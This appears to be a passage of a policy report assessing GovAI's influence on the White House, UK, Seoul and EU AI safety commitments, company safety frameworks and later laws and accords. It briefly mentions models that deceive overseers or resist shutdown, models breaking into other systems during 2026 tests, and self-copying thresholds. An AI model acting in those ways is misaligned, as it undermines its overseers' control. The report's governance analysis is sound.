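4. **Timing.** A paper that came out after the text can't have shaped it, unless its ideas circulated earlier. A paper that came out before it may have gone unread.

A practice that many people recommend is poor evidence, however early GovAI recommended it. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that GovAI influenced a text. Leading developers already practised red-teaming, so it might appear in 99% of texts that GovAI influenced and 95% of texts that it didn't. Finding red-teaming in the text would hardly change the observer's mind:

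0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

An unusual phrase might appear in 30% of the texts that GovAI influenced and only 3% of the others. Finding it would raise the estimate to 91%:

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.03) ≈ 0.91

### Who promised what

Companies joined the White House commitments in three rounds (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

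Where the first version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), mentioned particular models, its commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. They would not have covered a company's next model if it only matched GPT-4. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied them to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

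The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* came out on 27 October 2023, five days before the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and the document, which had no signatories, gave readers something to compare those policies with. It describes nine processes and notes that many leading companies had already promised six of them in July. The other three are "responsible capability scaling", which ties safeguards to risk thresholds; preventing misuse; and checking training data.

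Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text.

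| | White House, 2023 | UK paper, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team models for misuse, harm to society and national security risks | Test before, during and after training, and again after release | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Outside scrutiny | Use external red-teams; reward outsiders who report flaws | Give independent evaluators enough time and deep access to the model | Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate"; explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" |
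| Reporting | Publish models' abilities and limits; share information on risks with companies and governments | Tell governments about a model before and during training and at release; report incidents and near misses | Publish a safety framework before the next summit; share further detail with governments "as appropriate" |
| Thresholds | None | Set risk thresholds, attach safeguards to them and prepare to pause | Set thresholds for intolerable risk; don't develop or deploy a model that can't be kept below them |

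The White House text left large gaps. Fortune (2023) noted that it called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology. Ee and O’Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* on GovAI's blog, pointed out that it didn't explain how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model. The White House text also gave no guidance on when to publish a model's weights, beyond stating that companies would release them "only when intended".

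The Seoul text filled the gap on release decisions by linking risk assessments to a decision to stop. It is less strict than the UK paper, perhaps because companies had to agree to it. The UK paper recommended thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. In Seoul, the companies agreed only that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold.

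### GovAI's part in the UK paper

The UK paper provides the best evidence of GovAI's influence on any of the three texts. The government lists GovAI among ten entries it thanks for contributions such as commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices. But it doesn't say which contributor suggested which practice, and the list also includes RAND, the Alan Turing Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as ARC Evals. The government also showed the paper to the companies before publishing it.

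One of the paper's seven footnotes cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung and many others that several GovAI researchers helped write. The citation supports a remark that some training data may make a model more dangerous, which is background to the advice on checking training data. None of GovAI's main papers on developers is about that subject.

The government did not cite the 2023 expert survey in its footnotes, but this is weak evidence against the survey's influence, because the government cited hardly anyone. It also did not cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had been published the month before and whose name closely resembles "responsible capability scaling".

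GovAI's research overlaps most closely with the UK paper on access for outside evaluators. The government wanted evaluators to be able to train a model further, test versions without safeguards and study families of related models. Bucknall and Trager recommended further training and access to model families in a paper published the same month. Anderljung and colleagues called for tests of models without safety training in November, after the UK paper was published. The government's thanks make it plausible that GovAI's researchers passed on these ideas before publishing them. Alternatively, people who had tried to test models under tight restrictions may have reached the same conclusions independently.

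The UK paper also advises developers to prepare for withdrawing a released model by warning customers, holding practice runs and deciding in advance who can approve the withdrawal. *Deployment corrections* had made similar recommendations in September 2023, but IAPS, which published it, is not on the government's list of contributors. Both papers may also have drawn on computer security, where such plans are routine.

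British officials also had their own expertise. The section on security relies heavily on guidance from government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Protective Security Authority. The suggestion that developers reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" uses a standard phrase from British safety regulation.

### What Seoul borrowed

The Seoul text borrows from the earlier government texts. One paragraph follows the White House commitments almost item by item, from red-teaming to using AI against the world's greatest challenges. The definition of frontier AI is nearly the same as in the UK paper, including the words "match or exceed the capabilities present in". This shared wording is strong evidence that the drafters worked from the earlier documents. Whatever GovAI contributed to the UK paper could have reached the Seoul text this way, without GovAI's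 further involvement.

GovAI's papers on thresholds and safety frameworks came too late to be a direct source for the Seoul commitments. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung published their paper on risk thresholds in June 2024, a month after the summit, and the grading rubric for frameworks followed later that year.

METR and the companies have a better claim than the Centre to the main idea in the Seoul text, the promise to write a safety framework. METR introduced frontier safety policies in 2023, Anthropic published one that September, and OpenAI published another in December. On the day of the Seoul announcement, OpenAI wrote that the commitments aligned with "steps we have already taken" and gave its own framework as an example. The promise required little new work from OpenAI and Anthropic but much more from companies such as Samsung and Naver.

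Public statements about the drafting don't mention GovAI. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), South Korea's science minister says the companies established the commitments "in collaboration with the governments" of South Korea and the UK. The press release also quotes 22 people from outside those governments, including Garfinkel and METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Both welcome the commitments, but the release doesn't credit either with writing them. Garfinkel expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge individual companies.

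### GovAI's access to officials

GovAI describes several ways its work could have reached the people behind these texts. In its report on 2023, GovAI says it shared the survey's results widely with policymakers in the EU and the UK. It also wrote memos for British officials, lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published advice on goals for the Bletchley summit and spoke at the summit. In the United States, it answered official requests for comment on national AI priorities and AI accountability. In 2024, according to GovAI, some of its staff spent time at the same department and at the AI Security Institute, and GovAI attended the Seoul summit.

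The secondments could matter most, because they put GovAI's staff inside the department. GovAI says that its staff provided "implementation capacity" there in 2023, which might mean helping to write the UK paper or organising the summit. If a seconded researcher helped to write the paper, GovAI would have had a role in drafting it as well as being acknowledged in it.

The government's thanks confirm that GovAI contributed to the UK paper. The evidence for the secondments, the memos and the sharing of the survey comes from GovAI's own reports, which are partly meant for donors. GovAI says that it attended the Seoul summit and offered guidance on the summit series, but it does not claim to have drafted the commitments. It also claims no part in the White House commitments when describing its American policy work in 2023. GovAI has a reason to make its work sound influential, so it would probably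 have mentioned helping to write either text, unless it had agreed to keep the work confidential.

People who change jobs also take ideas with them. Anderljung had earlier been seconded to the UK Cabinet Office, and former GovAI fellows took posts at the AI Safety Institute. GovAI's head of partnerships left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. These moves make GovAI's influence more plausible, but outsiders have almost no way to trace it.

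### Weighing the rival explanations

The case for GovAI's influence is weakest for the White House commitments. Schuett and colleagues published their survey in May 2023, the month Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies, so officials could have read it before the July announcement. But the survey's most popular practices included several that developers already followed. Companies also had a commercial reason to protect their model weights, and Ee and O'Brien cite a White House adviser who said the government had already briefed leading developers on cybersecurity.

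The White House text omits GovAI's more distinctive ideas, such as structured access, internal audit and pausing when a model shows dangerous capabilities. The companies may have blocked some of these. Meta had published the weights of some of its most advanced models while most of the other companies held theirs back, so a shared rule on open release was unlikely no matter who proposed it.

The table compares the main practices. "Moderate" means that the UK paper closely resembles work by GovAI's researchers and that the government thanked GovAI for its help.

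| Practice and text | Related GovAI work | Earlier or rival source | Evidence of GovAI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and capability tests (all three) | 2023 survey; *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, led from Google DeepMind | Developers' own practice; ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Weak: mostly timing |
| Protecting model weights (all three) | 2023 survey | Companies' commercial interests; government security agencies | Weak: timing |
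| Deep access for evaluators (UK) | Bucknall and Trager | Experience of early testers | Moderate |
| Cautious release before open release (UK) | Shevlane; Seger and colleagues | OpenAI's releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Moderate |
| Separate roles in risk management (UK) | Schuett on the three lines and internal audit | Long-standing practice in banks | Weak: the idea is common |
| Thresholds tied to safeguards (UK, Seoul) | Survey statement on pausing; Alaga and Schuett | METR's proposal; Anthropic's policy | Weak: the name points to Anthropic |
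| Withdrawing a released model (UK) | None; *Deployment corrections* came from IAPS | Computer security | None specific to this practice |
| Checking training data (UK) | *Frontier AI Regulation*, partly by GovAI | Earlier research on documenting datasets | A citation, but only for a background remark |

No drafter named a GovAI paper as the source of any of these practices. The rival explanations are strong, and for thresholds they are clearly better, but they don't rule out a smaller role for GovAI. The survey might have made officials who were choosing from a long list of company practices more confident in one that 50 of 51 experts endorsed.

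But officials did not simply follow the survey. Notifying other developers before a release was the only practice without majority support, yet all three texts encourage companies to share safety information with one another. The two practices differ somewhat, since a company can share lessons about risks without announcing its next product.

### Whether companies kept their promises

The most detailed study of the White House commitments found evidence that companies had met about half of what they promised. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two of the researchers separately scored each of 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and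 the whole team settled the rest.

The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The paper lists Adobe at 36.7%, probably a misprint, since the published averages match the scores only if Adobe scored 50%.

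Companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which 11 of them scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. If Google and Amazon, the only others to score, met one each, the lower figure is right:

(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

The results on testing and reporting were uneven. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments. They were also the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Half of the 16 companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. All of them published their models' capabilities, which also helps them sell the models.

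These scores measure what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments didn't oblige them to disclose anything. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose it would score zero. Other scores may be too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The 53% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of promises kept.

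The study also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments more closely. That would fit the view that the White House text largely described what leading developers were doing anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making such commitments, companies report what they have done about each one.

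MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the first year, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the article found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. The article relied on the companies' brief answers, so although the two assessments broadly agree, both depend on what companies chose to say.

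At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because it required companies to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Shortly before the summit, OpenAI described its own progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). In March, METR (2025) counted nine more frameworks than in its earlier analysis and noted that IBM and Samsung had issued similar documents. Ten of the 16 original signatories appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu do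 not.

The signatories promised to publish a framework, which was the easier commitment, and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, four signatories later weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. They could argue that this was consistent with what they signed. Under the Seoul text, companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why, and this permission covers the promise to stop.

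## From research to company frameworks and law

Three developers had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies signed. Legislators were working on the same subjects. GovAI's researchers later advised some companies on their frameworks, and one researcher helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

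### The first three frameworks

Anthropic wrote that it had designed its policy "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now METR, were developing. It thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice and, in its announcement, credited the group with originating the wider approach. Anthropic didn't mention GovAI in these acknowledgements. It also referred to emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the United States. GovAI was advising officials in all three places, so some of its ideas could have reached Anthropic that way, but Anthropic didn't say which proposals it meant.

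Other parts of the policy have other sources. Anthropic loosely modelled its "AI safety levels" on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It consulted the researchers behind a forthcoming report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights. It also noted that many of its basic safeguards overlapped with the commitments it had made to the White House that July.

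Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for better training methods. It would pause training if a model came close to a level for which safeguards were not ready. The tests had a sixfold safety margin. Suppose Model A would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, so that the warning test triggers at 10. If Model A is just under the trigger at 9.9 units, the next test still comes well before 60:

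9.9 × 4 = 39.6

Four months earlier, Shevlane and colleagues, including some from Anthropic and some from GovAI, had recommended regular tests during training. But Anthropic credited ARC Evals with instrumental help on its evaluation procedures, so GovAI probably contributed little to this part of the policy.

The origins of OpenAI's framework are harder to trace. In late October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, OpenAI announced a team to study catastrophic risks and said it was writing a policy. By then METR had published its proposal, Anthropic had a framework, and the British government had asked developers for their safety policies. Any of these could explain why OpenAI wrote one. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, worked on governance at OpenAI until that autumn. GovAI's ideas could have reached OpenAI through Leung, but this is not evidence that Leung worked on the framework.

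Google DeepMind has the closest personal link to GovAI, whose founder, Allan Dafoe, co-wrote the post that introduced the company's framework. The framework relies on "early warning evaluations", which are meant to show when a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had presented Shevlane and colleagues' paper as an early warning system for new AI risks. The shared wording suggests that the framework drew on the company's own research, in which GovAI was a minor partner.

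### GovAI's advice to companies

GovAI reports that in 2024 it gave feedback to some companies on the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Garfinkel wrote in the same report that leading companies' frameworks had drawn on GovAI's research and expertise. GovAI says that in 2025 its researchers advised developers on designing and implementing frameworks, and that companies writing safety policies asked for its input more often.

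GovAI has not disclosed which companies it advised, what it told them or what they changed. Its "feedback" could have led a company to correct two unclear sentences in a finished draft or to rewrite its thresholds, or the company could have ignored it. GovAI has said only in general terms that companies used its work, so outsiders would need to see the drafts to know which of these happened.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because companies may be more willing to show an unfinished policy to someone who won't publish it. But GovAI also judges frameworks in public, and when its researchers criticised the clauses on competitors in several companies' frameworks, readers could not tell whether GovAI had advised any of those companies. GovAI could name the companies it advises, with their consent, and still keep the advice confidential.

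The best-documented contact is a conference that GovAI held with the UK AI Security Institute in November 2024, three months before the frameworks were due. It was attended by 100 people from universities, civil society and the companies that had signed in Seoul, and speakers presented 51 papers. GovAI says the discussion produced several areas of consensus, but its annual report doesn't list them. Companies therefore had the chance to hear the research before the deadline, but the conference isn't evidence of which papers they used, and many of the ideas presented came from outside GovAI.

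In February 2025, GovAI also hosted a closed reception in Paris on the role of third parties in safety frameworks. It followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets guests use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule encourages frank discussion, but it also makes it almost impossible to trace a later change in a company's policy to the event.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU provides the clearest case of a GovAI researcher helping to write rules for developers. Markus Anderljung helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair of the group covering how companies govern risk internally. Other GovAI staff gave the European Commission's research centre expert opinions on the scope of the AI Act.

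The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets them, while a company that refuses, as Meta did, has to show it some other way. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

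Signatories must write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. The framework must set out risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier and the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under those criteria. Before releasing the model, they must also send the AI Office a report on it.

The code also requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the whole process is adequate. It gives a head of internal audit as an example of who could provide the assurance. This closely resembles the division of work Schuett proposed for AI companies in 2022. One of Schuett's colleagues was a vice-chair of the group responsible for this part of the code.

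The case for GovAI's influence is therefore stronger here than for any of the voluntary commitments, but it is still incomplete. Banks had used the same division for years, hundreds of companies, researchers and campaigners took part in the drafting, and Anderljung led the group with others. His role makes it likely that GovAI's research was considered, but it doesn't show which clauses would have been different without that research.

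### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require frameworks, but they rely more on disclosure. The table compares the main duties of the largest developers.

| | EU AI Act, as the code applies it | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Write one, give it to the AI Office, assess it at least yearly | Publish one, follow it, review it yearly | Publish one and follow it |
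| Outside assessment | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Explain how the company uses third parties | Explain how the company uses third parties |
| Incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
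| Status in late 2026 | Duties since August 2025; the Commission's power to fine since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of the three requires a favourable outside audit before every release. The EU code comes closest, but it lets a company go without independent evaluators if its model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. Under SB 53, a developer could release a model that no outsider had examined, provided it reported this truthfully. Nearly all the experts in the 2023 survey wanted an audit before release.

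The duty to report incidents goes further than most companies' earlier promises, because a company can't wait for a complete explanation before reporting. The deadlines differ, so a company that operates in all three places may have to meet three deadlines for the same accident. The definitions of a reportable incident also differ, so a company may have to report an event in the EU but not in California.

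Under SB 53, California can fine a developer that violates its own published framework. The developer may change the framework, but it must publish any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The state can therefore penalize a developer more easily for violating its framework than for adopting a weak one.

The company also chooses which document it uses to meet its legal duties. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks". Breaching the policy therefore does not automatically breach California law, although SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Finding out which promises a court could enforce requires reading both the policy and the relevant compliance framework.

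GovAI's role in the American laws is much less clear than its role in the EU code. GovAI's description of its 2025 policy work in the United States mentions export promotion, the effect of AI on jobs and the cost of data centres, but neither state law. Its planned research for 2026 on complying with the new rules included how to audit developers and how a company should treat the risk from competitors' models. That research could affect how companies carry out the laws, even if GovAI did not help write them.

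### How the frameworks changed

The successive versions of Anthropic's policy show most clearly how a framework can become stricter in some places and looser in others. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks acceptable. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment. The table compares the original version with the April 2026 version.

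| Subject | September 2023 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it does not yet match them | Looser |
| Competitors' models | Don't count them when measuring how much risk a model adds | May count them in the case for going ahead | Looser |
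| Reporting | Publish test results where possible | Publish a report on overall risk every three to six months | Stricter |
| Outside review | Consult experts on tests and security | Commission a yearly review of procedure, and an outside review of some risk reports | Stricter |
| Staff who report breaches | Create a reporting process by the next safety level | Offer several recipients, protect staff from retaliation and update the board quarterly | Stricter |

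Anthropic's position on competitors changed the most. In 2023, it warned of a "race to the bottom" and wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. By 2026, it gave more weight to the danger of stopping alone. It said it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but this is a weak commitment because Anthropic could keep it without ever pausing.

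Anthropic also admits that it will often lack enough information to tell whether the conditions for a delay apply. To know that all its competitors can make a strong case for safety, it would need to see their evidence. If it had good evidence about only three of four competitors, the commitment to match them would not take effect, because the fourth might be careless.

Some thresholds became harder for outsiders to check. In 2023, one threshold was a 50% success rate on a set of tasks that tested whether a model could operate and copy itself without human help. An evaluator with access to the model could run the tasks. In April 2026, one way for a model to reach the threshold on automated research was for AI to double the rate of progress. Anthropic explains that if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean two years' growth in one:

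9 × 9 = 81

The new threshold is closer to the danger that worries Anthropic. But applying it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and Anthropic has most of the relevant evidence.

The outside reviews are a real but limited gain. Anthropic requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the threshold on automated research and the public version leaves out important information, though it aims for such reviews more widely. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, have 30 days to comment, and may criticise the company in public if they protect confidential information. But Anthropic selects the reviewers and can release a model before they finish.

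Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. In a later change log, Anthropic says that safety cases inspired the revision's new way of judging tests and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues at GovAI published their paper on safety cases later that October, so it is unlikely to have been the main source. Anthropic may have seen a draft, but safety cases were already common in other industries, and other researchers had proposed them for AI earlier that year.

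OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. The first version had covered persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and models acting on their own. The revision added AI systems that improve themselves to the catastrophic risks the framework tracks and removed persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. It also loosened the plan for outside review. OpenAI had first planned for independent third parties to audit its test results at intervals set inside the company, but it now promised to seek outside evaluations if it judged that a release warranted them and if they were available and feasible. A new clause on competitors also loosened the framework, although OpenAI attached more conditions to it than other companies did to theirs.

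Google DeepMind mostly widened its framework in 2025. In February it added measures against models that deceive their overseers, and in September it extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation and interference with people's ability to shut a model down. It also extended its safety case reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company. The changes did not settle whether the company would stop if a competitor carried on, the point on which the industry's promises have weakened most.

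For companies that signed the EU code, voluntary and legal commitments now differ. Anthropic's own policy no longer promises to stop whenever risks are too high, but the code allows a signatory to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Each signatory sets the criteria for that judgement, so the difference may be smaller in practice than the wording suggests. However, the AI Office can question those criteria, and nobody had the legal power to do so when Anthropic wrote its first policy.

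### The White House accord

The US federal government has continued to rely on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the commitments of 2023 and 2024, did not sign.

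*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company controls and monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls should also stop models from breaking into other systems, which several of the signatories' models had done during tests that year.

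The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories accepted, however, that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The table compares them with the nearest proposals in GovAI's 2023 work.

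| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Nearest proposal from 2023 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | An internal audit team that reports to the board | The deadline doesn't settle how independent the team will be |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Third-party audits before release | The auditor doesn't have to finish before a release |
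| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Safety restrictions and monitoring | A plan comes before any control |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Dangerous capability evaluations, and pausing if they find a danger | The deadline sets no level of danger at which a company must stop |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | A board risk committee | The company promises only to try |

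The similarity is not evidence that GovAI influenced the accord. Listed companies already have internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from both. Schuett drew on the same practice when proposing internal audit for AI developers. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, used to lead the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, so officials had a familiar model to draw on without reading any AI research.

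The deadlines will also be easy to meet before any auditing begins. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and give it nothing to examine until spring. Under the White House's wording, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean anything from reading a yearly report to watching tests as they run. None of the published dates is a deadline for the auditor to finish its work, and companies can still choose a quick, shallow review.

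Incident reporting is being handled separately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force is building a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and attempts to get round safeguards. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. But no new laws or rules were discussed at the first official meeting, on 15 October, so it is unclear what a company would risk by reporting late. That meeting started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology.
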